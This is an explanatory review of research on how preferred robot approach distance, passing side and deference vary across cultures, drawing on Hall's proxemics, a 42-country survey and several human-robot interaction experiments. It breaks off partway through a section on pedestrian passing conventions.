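# How Preferred Robot Distance, Touch and Deference Vary Across Cultures

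## Distance, touch and deference between people, and why robots raise the question again

Robots that work among people have to keep some distance from them, address them somehow, and either give way or keep going when paths cross. People differ in what they want from a robot in each of these situations, and since the late 2000s researchers have compared groups in different countries to see whether these preferences vary by culture.

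Many of these points come up at once when a waist-high delivery robot rolls along a pavement and stops in front of a woman who has never seen one. It could stop half a metre from her or two metres away. If it has an arm, it could tap her elbow to get her attention, or it could just speak. It could say "Take your parcel" or ask whether she would mind taking it. If she steps left just as it turns the same way, one of them has to wait. An engineer who had never met her settled all of this beforehand, if only by leaving a setting unchanged.

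### The terms

Proxemics is the study of how people use space around one another, including the distances they keep. In *Proxemics* (1968), the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall wrote that he chose the word over "chaology", the study of empty space, and "oriology", the study of boundaries. Hall built on the work of the zoologist Heini Hediger, who had described how gulls space themselves evenly along a rail. Personal space is the area around a person that causes them discomfort when another person or a robot enters it.

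Politeness is wording and manner that keep the listener from feeling ordered about, criticised or ignored. Assertiveness is how strongly a robot pursues its own course of action, whether by moving first, asking people to move, proposing or insisting. A robot shows deference when it gives way to a person in movement, conversation or decisions. For example, the delivery robot defers if it lets the woman pass first.

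A robot that halts because someone has shouted "stop" or hit a red button is performing a safety function rather than showing deference, and that function must work the same way in every culture. Experiments can blur this distinction, because the same button can stop a robot or record a preferred distance. Syrdal, Koay and colleagues (2007), in *A personalized robot companion?*, had 33 staff and students of the University of Hertfordshire wait in a living room while a PeopleBot, a wheeled research robot, approached them. Participants pressed a button when they wanted it to come no nearer. In some trials the press stopped the robot, while in others it only recorded the participant's preference and the robot kept coming. Overall, the chosen distances did not differ systematically between the two arrangements, though outgoing participants let the robot come closer when the button stopped it.

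### Hall's four zones

In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), Hall describes how he identified distances between people partly by changes in his voice. He talked to the linguist George Trager, who stood still, from nearer and farther away, and they measured the gap whenever they agreed that Hall's voice had shifted. This gave eight distances. After further observing people in social situations, Hall reduced these to four zones, measured in feet and inches, each with a close and a far phase.

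| Zone | Close phase | Far phase | What Hall associated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Touching | 6–18 in (15–46 cm) | Comforting, wrestling, whispering |
| Personal | 1.5–2.5 ft (46–76 cm) | 2.5–4 ft (76–122 cm) | Close enough to grasp the other person, then "arm's length" |
| Social | 4–7 ft (1.2–2.1 m) | 7–12 ft (2.1–3.7 m) | Colleagues and casual gatherings, then formal business |
| Public | 12–25 ft (3.7–7.6 m) | 25 ft or more (7.6 m) | Formal speech, important public figures |

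The boundaries fall where what people can sense or reach changes. The intimate zone ends where people stop feeling the warmth of each other's bodies. Beyond about four feet, a person cannot easily get their hands on someone else, and one of Hall's subjects called that line the "limit of domination". At twelve feet, an alert person still has time to dodge.

Later writers round Hall's numbers in different ways. Syrdal and colleagues put the zone boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 metres. A robot programmed to keep "Hall's social distance" might stop at 1.2 metres or at 1.5, depending on which paper its programmer followed.

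Hall based his zones on observations of, and interviews with, healthy middle-class adults, mostly natives of the north-eastern seaboard of the United States and many of them from business and the professions. He called the result "a first approximation" and wrote that it did not represent even American behaviour in general. The distances also varied within that group, since noise, dim light and anger all draw people closer together. According to *Interpersonal Distance in the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, controlled experiments since then have confirmed that personal space is roughly circular but have repeatedly found a smaller circle, with a radius of about one metre.

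Hall was interested in the contrast between cultures, which he had noticed while training Americans for service abroad. The Americans complained that people stood "too close", and when they stepped back to a comfortable distance, their hosts thought they were cold and aloof. One Arab acquaintance asked Hall, "What's the matter? Does he think I smell bad?" Both sides saw meaning in the distance, and each interpreted it by the norms of its own culture.

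### Two ways of sorting countries

Research on robots and culture relies on two schemes to make predictions from such contrasts. The older one, Hall's, divides cultures into high-contact ones, where people stand close and touch often, and low-contact ones, where they do not. He put southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries in the high-contact group, and North America, northern Europe and Asia in the low-contact group.

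Early tests mostly supported him. *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19* (Gokmen, Turen and colleagues, 2020) summarises several, including a study by Watson of foreign students in the United States, in which Arabs, Latin Americans and south-east Europeans kept smaller personal spaces than northern Europeans, Pakistanis and other Asians. But many of the early studies, like Watson's, compared students who were all living in one country, and foreign students in America are a questionable stand-in for people in their home countries. Results for Asia were mixed, and nobody had studied Africa.

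The other scheme comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who gave countries a score for individualism. People in high-scoring countries think of themselves as independent and value their autonomy within a group, while people in low-scoring, or collectivist, countries rely heavily on close ties inside their own group. Collectivists may therefore stand closer together, at least to members of their own group. However, the score describes a country, so it can't be used to determine with certainty how individualist the person in front of a robot is. Any measure based on nationality has the same weakness.

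### The 42-country survey

The largest dataset on human distances comes from Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*. In 2013 they gave the same paper questionnaire to 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries, including some in Africa. They sought ordinary residents rather than students, recruiting through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls. Participants saw two human figures, A and B, at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. They imagined being A and marked how close B could come while a conversation stayed comfortable, once with B as a stranger, once as an acquaintance and once as a close person.

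Argentinians let strangers come closest, at 76 to 80 cm, and Romanians kept them farthest away, at 130 to 140 cm. The figures vary, probably because the article itself shows the country averages only on a graph, and readers have taken slightly different numbers from it. Hosie (2017), in *How personal space boundaries vary in different countries*, gives 76 cm for Argentina and 130 cm for Romania, while Jarrett (2017), in *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*, gives 80 and 140 cm. Gokmen and colleagues measured the graph pixel by pixel. The order of the countries is clearer. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* lists Peru, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria after Argentina at the close end, and Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda after Romania at the far end. Americans came thirteenth closest, at about 35 inches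 (89 cm), one place ahead of Germans.

Romania's place at the top is somewhat uncertain. The sample was only 56 people, 48 of them women. If Romanians vary about as much as Croatians do, chance alone could shift the Romanian average by about 8 cm either way. That could easily change the order at the top of the table, but it would not move Romania down to the middle.

The overall average distances that Sorokowska and colleagues report from this survey are best not used. The figures, 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close persons, match the intercepts of their statistical model, which are its predictions when every other variable is zero. They cannot be the real averages, because the figure for close persons is lower than that of any single country. The lowest country figure, Norway's, was about 40 cm.

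Sex and age had very small effects. Women wanted strangers about 3.7 cm farther away than men did, and acquaintances about 2.7 cm farther, with no difference for close persons. In most earlier studies, by contrast, women stood closer than men. The questionnaire did not say whether the other person was a man or a woman. Each year of age added 0.08 cm to the distance from acquaintances and close persons, so a seventy-year-old would want about 4 cm more than a twenty-year-old. Age made no detectable difference with strangers.

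Climate had a larger effect. For each additional degree of average annual temperature, the preferred distance from strangers was 0.8 cm shorter, while the distance from close persons was 1.3 cm longer. The researchers speculate about a few explanations, such as huddling against the cold and fear of infection in the heat.

#### Where the results go against the contact scheme

Argentina and Peru fit Hall's scheme, but Saudi Arabia does not. Saudi participants wanted strangers farther away than participants in 39 of the other countries did, including the United States, although the MIT Press Reader's *Proxemics 101* repeats the received view that people in the Middle East converse at closer range than Americans. Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person* points out that Saudis also kept people they were close to farther away than Argentinians kept strangers.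 Europe does not split neatly into north and south either. Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021) re-examined the European data in *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic* and found that participants in Portugal, like those in Norway and Germany, wanted strangers about a metre away or more. Greek participants did prefer closer distances, as the scheme predicts.

Preferred distance also depends on who is approaching. Romanians kept strangers farther away than anyone else did, yet were among those who let close persons come nearest. Distance from strangers correlated fairly well with distance from acquaintances (.69) but much less with distance from close persons (.38), so a single label of high or low contact can't capture how distance varies with the relationship.

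A defender of Hall could fairly reply that the participants marked a line on paper and were not observed in conversation. Hall thought people set their distances mostly outside awareness, and he warned in 1968 that asking about them directly would reveal little. Someone in Riyadh might well ask for a wide gap on a questionnaire and stand close at the market. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how close Saudis actually stand, but much better evidence of what they say they want. Choosing a short stopping distance for a robot in Riyadh because of the contact label would go against that stated preference.

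Collectivism was no better a predictor of distance. Sorokowska and colleagues measured it with an index of in-group favouritism instead of Hofstede's score, because the index covers more countries, and found no significant link with any of the three distances. This result doesn't support the guess that collectivists stand closer, though it doesn't test Hofstede's score directly.

Variation within a country may matter more to a robot designer than differences between countries. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports that 614 people in Croatia preferred an average distance of 108.9 cm from strangers, with a standard deviation of 28.7 cm. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of Croatians fall between 80 and 138 cm. That range covers nearly the whole gap between the Argentinian and Romanian averages.

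Average preferred distances also change over time. *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (2024) compared nearly 14,000 answers from two international surveys, one from before the pandemic and one from May and June 2021. Preferred distances had grown by 54%, with increases in every country and for every kind of relationship. They may or may not have shrunk back since, which makes figures from 2013 a shaky basis for setting a robot's distance in centimetres today.

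### What may not carry over to robots

Even if the survey's figures for distance between people were perfect, a designer would still have to decide which ones to use for a robot. The survey covered strangers, acquaintances and close persons, and a robot doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. A delivery robot is presumably a stranger, but a care robot that has been in the house for a year is harder to classify.

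Some evidence suggests that people's habits with one another partly carry over to robots. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a paper on wearable robotic limbs, cites studies with small humanoids such as the knee-high Nao, in which people kept human-like personal space and judged a very close or very fast approach to be unfriendly or intrusive. But robots vary more than people do in size and speed. *SensHRPS* (2025), a study that uses eye-tracking to detect discomfort near a robot, summarises earlier findings that the preferred distance changes with a robot's size, direction of movement, facial expressiveness and social role. People often want taller or more human-like machines farther away.

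Hall's explanation of the zones suggests why the distances might differ for robots. The intimate zone feels intimate partly because of the other person's warmth, breath and smell, which most robots largely lack. The "limit of domination" at four feet depends on the length of a human arm, so it would be farther out for a robot with a longer reach and may not exist for one without arms. Twelve feet leaves time to dodge a person on foot, but less time to dodge a faster robot.

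A robot's intent can also be harder to read than a person's. When a man walks up to someone at a bus stop, his face and pace usually show whether he wants directions or means harm, and people have had a lifetime of practice at reading such signs. A robot that rolls up and stops may be about to speak or turn, or its software may have crashed. *S.E.A.G.R* (2026), which describes a robot that adapts its greetings to culture and mood, cites experiments in which a robot's motion affected how willing people were to approach it, and in which trust influenced the distance they kept. If so, two people from the same town could want quite different distances from the same robot because only one of them trusts it.

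The last difference is that a robot does not belong to a culture. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020), a review of 50 studies, points out that humans have no evolutionary history of dealing with robots as they have with one another. It adds that the research so far is hard to generalise from because it uses small samples and mismatched methods. When a person stands at an unexpected distance, others can readily explain it by deciding that the person is foreign, rude or fond of them. Syrdal and colleagues note that social status, which also affects how close people stand, is awkward to assign to a machine. The Arab who wondered whether the American thought he smelled bad assumed that stepping back meant something. When a delivery robot stops two metres short, some people may look for a meaning, and others may assume that this is where the sensor triggers. The woman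 on the pavement may expect the robot to follow local manners, the manners of the country that built it, or no manners at all.

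## How close a robot may come

To measure how close a robot may come, researchers usually drive it towards a person until that person says stop. Other studies let people position the robots by hand, show people pictures online, or track their eyes during a conversation. The method matters when comparing cultures because the two best-known comparisons, one of Arabs and Germans and the other of Americans, Chinese and Argentinians, used different methods, and neither used the usual one.

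### How researchers measure a comfortable distance

Stop-distance tests can give very different results. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021) describes two examples. In experiments by Walters and colleagues, about 40% of participants were comfortable with a robot less than 45 cm away, which is inside Hall's intimate zone, and the others preferred around 120 cm, similar to the distance they would keep from a person. When Torta and colleagues asked older people to stop a small humanoid at a comfortable distance for interaction, they stopped it at 160 to 180 cm. The robots, their behaviour and the participants all differed, so it is unclear which of these caused the gap.

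Walters and colleagues suspected that the 40% did not see the robot as a social being. People don't keep a personal distance from objects such as fridges. If the suspicion is right, a very short stopping distance shows only that someone did not keep a personal distance from this robot, not that they have a small personal space around robots in general.

The method also lets participants stop the robot with a word or a button, which people on the street can't do. Knowing this, they may let it come nearer than they otherwise would, as the outgoing participants did in Syrdal and colleagues' experiment. The wording of the instructions probably matters too, since participants may be told to stop the robot when they feel uncomfortable, which measures a limit, or where they would like to talk, which measures a preference. Whether the robot or the person approaches seems to matter less. Takayama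 and Pantofaru tested a robot of roughly human size in 2009 and found no difference between the distances people chose when the robot approached them and when they approached it.

Neggers and colleagues took the control away. In Eindhoven, 41 people stood on footprints taped to the floor while a robot passed them 24 times, in front, behind, to the left or to the right, at one of three distances. For 20 of them the robot was Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall, and for the other 21 it was a box-like warehouse vehicle. After every pass they rated their comfort from 1 to 7. The ratings showed no sharp boundary where comfort gave way to discomfort. Comfort C rose with distance d along a curve that was steep at first and then flattened:

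C = 1 + a × (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

Here a sets how high comfort can rise, and σ sets how much distance that takes. When Pepper passed in front of people, the best-fitting values were a = 6.15 and σ = 41.5 cm. With these values, the formula gives a comfort of 3.8 at about 46 cm and 5.55 at about 68 cm, measured from the centre of the person to the centre of the robot. The researchers offer the lower comfort level as an example for a robot that prioritises efficiency, and the higher for one that prioritises people's comfort. Someone must therefore decide how much comfort is enough before the data can give a stopping distance, and in this example the choice changes that distance by about 22 cm.

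People were less comfortable when the robot passed behind them. Pepper's curve for the back levels off at about 4.9, so according to the formula extra distance would not make up for the robot being out of sight, although the researchers tested nothing beyond 90 cm. Some participants said they could hear the robot and feel the floor vibrate without knowing where it was going. *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* (2025) reports what looks like the opposite, with participants wanting more distance from a robot that approached from the front. Both findings can be true, because a robot coming straight at someone poses a different problem from one going past. Neggers and colleagues found no significant link between comfort and nationality, but this was a weak test because their 41 participants all came from one Dutch university's participant database.

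Studies that use pictures or online tasks reach far more people than those with a physical robot, and in several countries at once. In *Interpersonal Distance Preferences in Human-Robot Interactions* (Robophilosophy, 2025), Kühne and colleagues gave 66 people an online Go/No-Go task, in which participants press a key for some items and hold back for others. Quick responses leave less time to work out a sensible answer. But no robot approaches the participants, so they don't hear its motors, sense its weight or face any risk of injury.

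In *SensHRPS*, 19 people from a German university, originally from countries including Turkey, Iran, India, Russia and Germany, sat on a tall chair and chatted with Ameca, a humanoid 187 cm tall with silicone skin. They talked for three minutes at each of four distances, starting at 2 metres and moving to 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres. Average comfort on a ten-point scale fell only from 8.32 at 2 metres to 7.64 at 0.5 metres. Distance had a significant effect overall, but no two positions differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone went through the distances in the same order, so they had already talked to Ameca for nine minutes by the time it was half a metre away. Growing used to the robot may have offset much of the discomfort of having it closer.

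Eye tracking can't yet replace asking people whether they are comfortable. The best program for guessing comfort from the eye recordings was right 67% of the time. The published scores imply that 49 of the 76 recordings had the same label, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right about 64% of the time. The most useful signal was the smallest pupil size in each recording. Pupils also respond to light and mental effort, and the researchers kept the lighting constant but could not keep the conversations equally demanding.

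Combining results from all these methods is laborious. For their meta-analysis, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had to get some distances by email and estimate others from the figures and text of the original articles.

### Arab and German participants with two small robots

Later work on culture and robot distance most often starts from an experiment by Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013). *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots* recruited 12 Arab and 12 German participants, six men and six women in each group. The experiment used two Nao robots, each 56 cm tall. One stood in the room, switched on but silent and still, and the experimenter handed the other to the participant. Neither robot approached the participant, and the experiment did not use ratings.

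In one task, participants imagined the two robots having a friendly conversation and placed the second robot at a comfortable distance from the first. In the other, they imagined joining the conversation, so they placed the second robot and then chose where to stand. The researchers expected the Arab participants to choose shorter distances in both tasks, since Hall's contact scheme and Hofstede's individualism scores both suggest this. According to a textbook they cite, two Arabs in conversation are about 23 to 25 cm apart, and two European Americans about 51 cm apart.

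| Distance | Arab participants, mean (SD) | German participants, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot to robot, robots talking alone | 39.8 cm (8.3) | 42.3 cm (8.2) |
| Robot to robot, person included | 60.2 cm (18.6) | 59.1 cm (17.7) |
| Person to robots | 65.8 cm (19.7) | 85.6 cm (26.3) |

The Germans stood about 20 cm farther from the robots than the Arabs did, but both groups placed the robots almost the same distance apart, at about 40 cm when the robots were alone and about 60 cm when a person joined them. The samples are tiny, but the agreement at 40 cm is fairly informative because participants varied so little there. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the table runs from Germans placing the robots about 4 cm closer together than Arabs did to placing them about 10 cm farther apart. This excludes a difference of 20 cm and narrowly excludes one of about 12 cm, which would be proportionally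 the same as the difference in the last row.

Eresha and colleagues suggest that both groups saw the robots as outsiders who belonged to neither culture. A simpler explanation is that people arranging two knee-high robots don't feel when the distance is too close, as they can when they join a conversation themselves. They may instead picture how people generally stand when they talk and scale that down to the robots' size. Forty centimetres is about 70% of a Nao's height, and the same proportion for an adult of 170 cm would be 1.2 metres, an ordinary distance for a conversation. On either explanation, how far apart people think two robots should stand is poor evidence of how close they want a robot to stand to them.

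#### How secure the 20 cm gap is

The paper reports the difference in where people stood as significant at p < .01, meaning that a gap this large would turn up less than once in a hundred such experiments if Arabs and Germans did not really differ. Anyone can check this roughly from the published figures. An ordinary t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

t = (85.63 − 65.79) / √(19.69²/12 + 26.30²/12) = 19.84 / 9.48 ≈ 2.09

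With 24 participants, that corresponds to a p of about .048, just under the conventional threshold of .05. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly 40 cm. The result could have lost significance if one participant had stood at a different distance.

The researchers used planned contrasts within an analysis of variance covering all three distances, which probably explains the discrepancy. Such an analysis can pool the random variation from all three. Pooling the figures in the table raises t to about 2.75 and brings p just under .01. However, pooling assumes that answers vary about equally in every condition, and here the standard deviations run from 8 cm to 26 cm. The consistent placements in the robots-only task make the person-to-robot distances look more precise than they were. The plain t-test is more reliable here, and it supports a difference in the expected direction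 but gives little information about its size.

It is also uncertain whom the label "Arab" covers, because the paper does not give the 12 participants' countries. Saudis, at least, said in the 42-country survey that they wanted strangers to stay unusually far away.

#### When the robots moved

Eresha and colleagues then tested whether people prefer a robot that keeps their own group's distance. The participants were again 12 Arabs and 12 Germans, mostly the same people. The two Naos began 1.5 metres away, talking to each other in gibberish so that the content could not influence anyone. They then looked at the participant, walked over, said "hello" and carried on in gibberish. Every participant saw one version in which the robots stopped at 65 cm, the Arab distance from the first experiment, and another in which they stopped at 85 cm, the German distance.

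Half of each group preferred the nearer version and half the farther one. This doesn't show that culture made no difference, because the experiment had several problems. About half of the participants had not noticed that the distances differed. The robots sometimes looked away because their face detection had picked up something in the background, and some people found this rude. The robots' gibberish unsettled several participants, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them.

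The researchers then looked only at the 13 people who had noticed the difference and had not been distracted. Five of the six Arabs in this subgroup preferred the Arab distance. Of the seven Germans, four preferred the German distance, two preferred the Arab one, and one had no preference. Nine of the twelve who expressed a preference therefore picked their own group's distance. If all twelve had chosen at random, nine or more would have done so about 7% of the time, and the researchers selected this subgroup only after finding no effect in the full sample. They rightly call the data inconclusive.

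Negative attitudes towards robots were a better predictor of which version participants preferred. Participants had filled in a questionnaire on these attitudes before the robots moved. The Arab and German averages were nearly equal, at 3.19 and 3.25, but people who went on to prefer the nearer version had averaged 2.75 and those who preferred the farther one 3.68. This difference was significant and did not depend on which group they belonged to.

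### Americans, Chinese and Argentinians judge a robot joining a family

In *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group*, Joosse, Poppe and colleagues (2014) could reach more people by using the online method, with 86 participants in the United States, 66 in Argentina and 29 in China. Participants rated how appropriate it was for a robot to join a family at each of six distances, from 1 to 7.

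All three groups disliked seeing the robot in the family's intimate zone. Positions there averaged 3.14, compared with 4.61 for positions farther out. This is the survey's firmest result, and it is useful to designers because it held in countries that differ widely on other measures.

The differences between the countries did not follow Hall's scheme. Hall classed Asian cultures as low-contact, but the Chinese participants considered closer approaches more appropriate than the Americans did. The Chinese participants' ratings also changed less from one position to the next, and fell again at the farthest positions, as if a robot that far away was not joining in. The Argentinians scored as a higher-contact group than the Americans but gave similar ratings.

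Age is one of several less interesting explanations that could account for the Chinese result, since the groups differed in age. It is unlikely to have had much direct effect, though. Sorokowska and colleagues found no detectable effect of age on the distance people wanted from strangers, and in Neggers and colleagues' experiments older participants were only slightly more comfortable with a passing robot (a correlation of .13). Age could still matter indirectly, for example if younger people had seen more robots.

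The small Chinese sample is a bigger worry. Ratings in Joosse and colleagues' study may have varied about as much as those in the Eindhoven experiments, which also used a seven-point scale and had a standard deviation of about 1.7. If so, the average of 29 people could easily be off by 0.65 points, and the average of 86 people by a little under 0.4. The worst and the better positions differed by only about 1.5 points overall, so an error of 0.65 points could noticeably change the shape of the Chinese curve.

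The third possibility is that Chinese participants used the scale differently, by avoiding strong answers. This would move their low ratings up and their high ratings down towards the middle, flattening the curve. They would then rate a robot close to the family higher than Americans did, even if both groups felt the same about it. So the higher ratings for close positions are weak evidence of a Chinese preference for closeness. The drop at the far end is harder to explain this way, because avoiding strong answers squeezes the ratings together but leaves the six positions in the same order. It cannot turn a curve that levels off into one that drops. If a larger sample showed the same drop, it would be good evidence that Chinese participants wanted the robot to come nearer.

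The Argentinian result rests on more people, and it is a problem for setting a robot's distance by a country's contact label. But it does not strongly contradict the 42-country survey, in which Argentinians let strangers come closest of all. Americans were also towards the close end in that survey, and a six-position scale may be too coarse to separate the two groups.

As in Eresha and colleagues' robots-only task, the survey participants were onlookers who judged how far a robot should stand from other people, not from themselves. In Eresha's study, the Arabs and Germans agreed when they arranged the robots from outside and differed only when they stood among them. The survey may therefore miss some of the differences that would appear if a real robot approached the participants' own families.

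### When a person drives the robot

A telepresence robot is a screen and camera on wheels that someone drives remotely, so the driver's habits determine how close it comes to other people. In *My Telepresence, My Culture?*, Shen, Tennent and colleagues (2018) had 774 people in the United States and India take the driver's role in an online simulation. Participants from the two countries differed in how close they brought the robot to other people, and the difference was consistent with earlier research on the distances people keep from each other.

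This is by far the largest of these experiments, but it answers a different question. It shows that drivers follow their own country's habits when steering a robot, but not how the people they approach, who may live in another country, feel about the distance. Someone in Delhi who drives a robot around an office in Chicago keeps Indian distances from American colleagues. Shen and colleagues discuss what this means for designers who want to automate the steering of such robots. Software that takes over the last two metres has to follow somebody's habits, and the driver's may differ from those of the people in the office.

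Driving a robot through a camera also changes distances for everyone. *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot* reports a Tallinn study of 24 people. Those using a robot chose shorter distances than are normal face to face, whichever type of robot they used. A narrow view or a poor sense of depth might explain this. Such effects should be much the same in India and the United States, so they don't obviously account for the difference between the two countries. But they make the distances in centimetres a poor guide for a robot that steers itself.

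A person approached by a telepresence robot may react to its driver as well as to the machine. *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites research in which people approached a robot differently depending on whether they thought it was acting by itself or under someone's control. *Investigating the Influence of Cultural Backgrounds on Proxemics to Telepresence Robots* (Prilla and Njoya Mouliom, 2025) studies the person being approached. Cultural differences are harder to interpret with these robots than with a Nao, because people may also react to the nationality of the driver on the screen.

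### Culture beside the other influences on distance

The 20 cm Arab–German difference is the only one from these cross-cultural experiments that can be given in centimetres for a robot and a person in the same room. Several other influences on preferred distance are at least as large or better supported by evidence.

Height doesn't neatly explain the results above, although people often want taller robots farther away. The older people in Torta and colleagues' test kept a small humanoid more than a metre and a half away, while people who sat half a metre from the 187 cm Ameca rated their comfort at 7.64 out of 10. Part of this difference may be because the small robot walked and Ameca stayed in place. People may also want a short robot farther away because talking to a 56 cm machine from close up means looking almost straight down.

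A robot that stops at the distance a culture prefers may still make people uncomfortable if it approaches too fast. Neggers and colleagues ran both their robots at 0.35 metres per second, a very slow walking pace, and they cite early research in which people began to feel uncomfortable once a robot moved faster than about 1 metre per second. At 1 metre per second, a robot covers the 20 cm between the Arab and German averages in a fifth of a second.

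The effect of a robot's gaze on how far away people stay depends on whether they like the robot. In an experiment by Mumm and Mutlu (2011), summarised by Eresha and colleagues, 60 participants met a robot that was either likeable or not and that looked at them more or less. People who disliked the robot moved farther away when it looked at them more, and people who liked it did not. In Eresha and colleagues' own study, the robots' faulty gaze drew more comment than the distance the study was meant to test.

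How close people let a robot come can also depend on the robot's task and on the person. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites evidence that people let a robot come closer when they interact with it physically than when it only moves through the same room. It also cites a study in which timid and nervous people wanted more distance and proactive people wanted less. *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020) lists further factors, including people's general attitude to robots, their experience with them, and whether they have owned a pet.

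These differences add up to wide variation between individuals. *Come Closer* (2023) found that people stood between 23 cm and 2.08 metres from a stationary robot receptionist. These are the extremes across two versions of the robot, one introverted in manner and one extroverted, so they exaggerate how much ordinary visitors differ. Still, a receptionist that stayed 20 cm farther from Germans than from Arabs would be making a small adjustment compared with that range of nearly two metres.

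Familiarity may change preferred distance faster than other factors do. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* reports that in one earlier study people let a robot come closer over the first one or two sessions, and that their preferences then stayed fairly steady. Most cross-cultural results come from people's first meeting with a robot, or from people who never met one. Eresha and colleagues saw most of their participants twice but changed the task in between, so their data cannot show whether the Arab–German gap would have lasted into a second session.

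## Passing, yielding and asking people to move

A delivery robot passes many people for each one it serves. Its distance from them still matters, but it also has to choose a side to pass on, and either the robot or the person has to wait when there is room for only one.

### Conventions and preferences

How close a robot should come depends on the comfort of the person it is passing. If a pedestrian wants a robot to stay 1.2 metres away, a robot that does so suits her, even if everyone else in her town would be happy with 80 cm. The side to pass on, however, is a convention, because people follow the local habit expecting others to do the same. The pedestrian probably doesn't mind which side she takes, as long as the robot doesn't head for the same one.

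The table below shows the outcomes when she and the robot meet head-on, first for her and then for the robot's errand. A 1 means they pass smoothly, and a 0 means they get in each other's way. "Right" and "left" are each party's own.

| | Robot keeps right | Robot keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Woman keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A robot and a pedestrian pass smoothly if both keep right or both keep left, so the robot's best choice depends only on what local people usually do. If a share p of them keep right and the rest keep left, a robot that keeps right passes smoothly with probability p, and one that keeps left does so with probability 1 − p. The robot should therefore keep right whenever p is more than a half.

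A real preference for one side makes little difference. Suppose the woman likes walking on the left, and that this is worth an extra 0.2 to her whatever happens. In a town where 90% of people keep right, she gets 0.9 on average by keeping right and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 by keeping left. Keeping right is better for her as long as more than 60% of people do the same.

### A robot on the wrong side

Pedestrians in North America usually keep right. In *Unclogging Our Arteries*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) deliberately broke this convention by having a robot always move to its own left when it met someone in a test corridor at the University of Texas. The robot moved when the person was 2.75 metres away, which left the person little time to react. In pilot runs, the two came within a metre of each other every time, which the researchers counted as a conflict.

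This fits the payoff table, but it doesn't measure how strong the American convention is, because the researchers did not report a comparison run with the robot on the right. The corridor was only 1.85 metres wide and had three lanes, so someone who kept walking down the middle would also have come within a metre of the robot.

The main experiment tested whether a signal could prevent the conflict. All 11 participants came into conflict with the robot when it blinked a strip of lights like a car's indicator, compared with 8 of 16 when a face on its screen turned towards the side it was about to take. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The turning face clearly helped, but a robot on the usual side might have needed the signal less.

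### Which side people pass on

Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, provide the broadest data on local habits. They built their dataset, from July 2026, to train and test navigation software. It covers eight sites in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore, with 29.35 hours of recordings from human-controlled robots and 43.5 hours of overhead pedestrian tracking. The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so the pedestrian comparisons cover seven sites in four countries.

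A program traced about 72,000 walking paths in the overhead video, and people corrected its mistakes. The researchers then found every pair of moving pedestrians who came within 4 metres of each other and noted where one was, relative to the other's direction of travel, when they were closest. Two people who both keep right have each other on their left as they pass.

Pedestrians mostly passed on the same side as local traffic. In Germany and the United States, they overwhelmingly passed on the right. In Singapore and at Miraikan, a Japanese science museum, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but less so in narrow corridors.

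The weaker pattern may come partly from the measure. When two people meet head-on and keep to the local side, both have the other person on their left or both on their right, depending on the convention. When they walk side by side in the same direction, one has the other person on the left and one on the right, whatever the convention. The Japanese and Singaporean sites were crowded, and people there often followed one another in lanes, so their data probably contain more of these uninformative side-by-side pairs. Both left-driving countries in the comparison had crowded sites, so the data can't show whether a quiet corridor in Singapore would have as clear a convention as one in Michigan.

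The space people kept in front of them differed much less. In open areas it was similar at every site, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. In corridors it was closer to 2.5 metres at the American and Singaporean sites. People accepted less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas, but Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing much of the variation in sideways distance to culture, because the corridors differed in width.

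The 4-metre cut-off weakens the evidence that frontal space is similar across sites. With this cut-off, even people who walked in straight lines, ignoring one another, would come within about 2 metres of each other on average. The cut-off therefore pulls every site's average towards the same value and could hide real differences.

Other differences between the sites make it hard to attribute any result to culture. Seven of the eight sites are university campuses, and the other is the museum, where visitors stroll and stop to look at exhibits. All the German recordings and many of the Singaporean ones were made outdoors, which may be why people walked faster there. The overhead cameras recorded how people moved but not which countries they came from, and campuses attract foreign students. The passing-side result is less affected by these problems than the others, because it matches a rule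 that people learn on the road.

### Whether people treat a robot the same way

A convention among pedestrians is useful to a robot only if people apply it to robots as well. Jakobowsky, Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2023), in *Gaze-Cues of Humans and Robots on Pedestrian Ways*, tested this with online videos in which a woman, a Pepper humanoid or a six-wheeled delivery robot came towards the camera. Participants pressed one key to step left and another to step right. The analysis covered 79 people recruited at a German university and 128 people living in countries that drive on the left. These are the shares who stepped right when the eyes looked straight ahead:

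| Who or what approached | Germany | Left-driving countries |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 60% | 34% |
| Delivery robot | 65% | 43% |
| Pepper | 41% | 34% |

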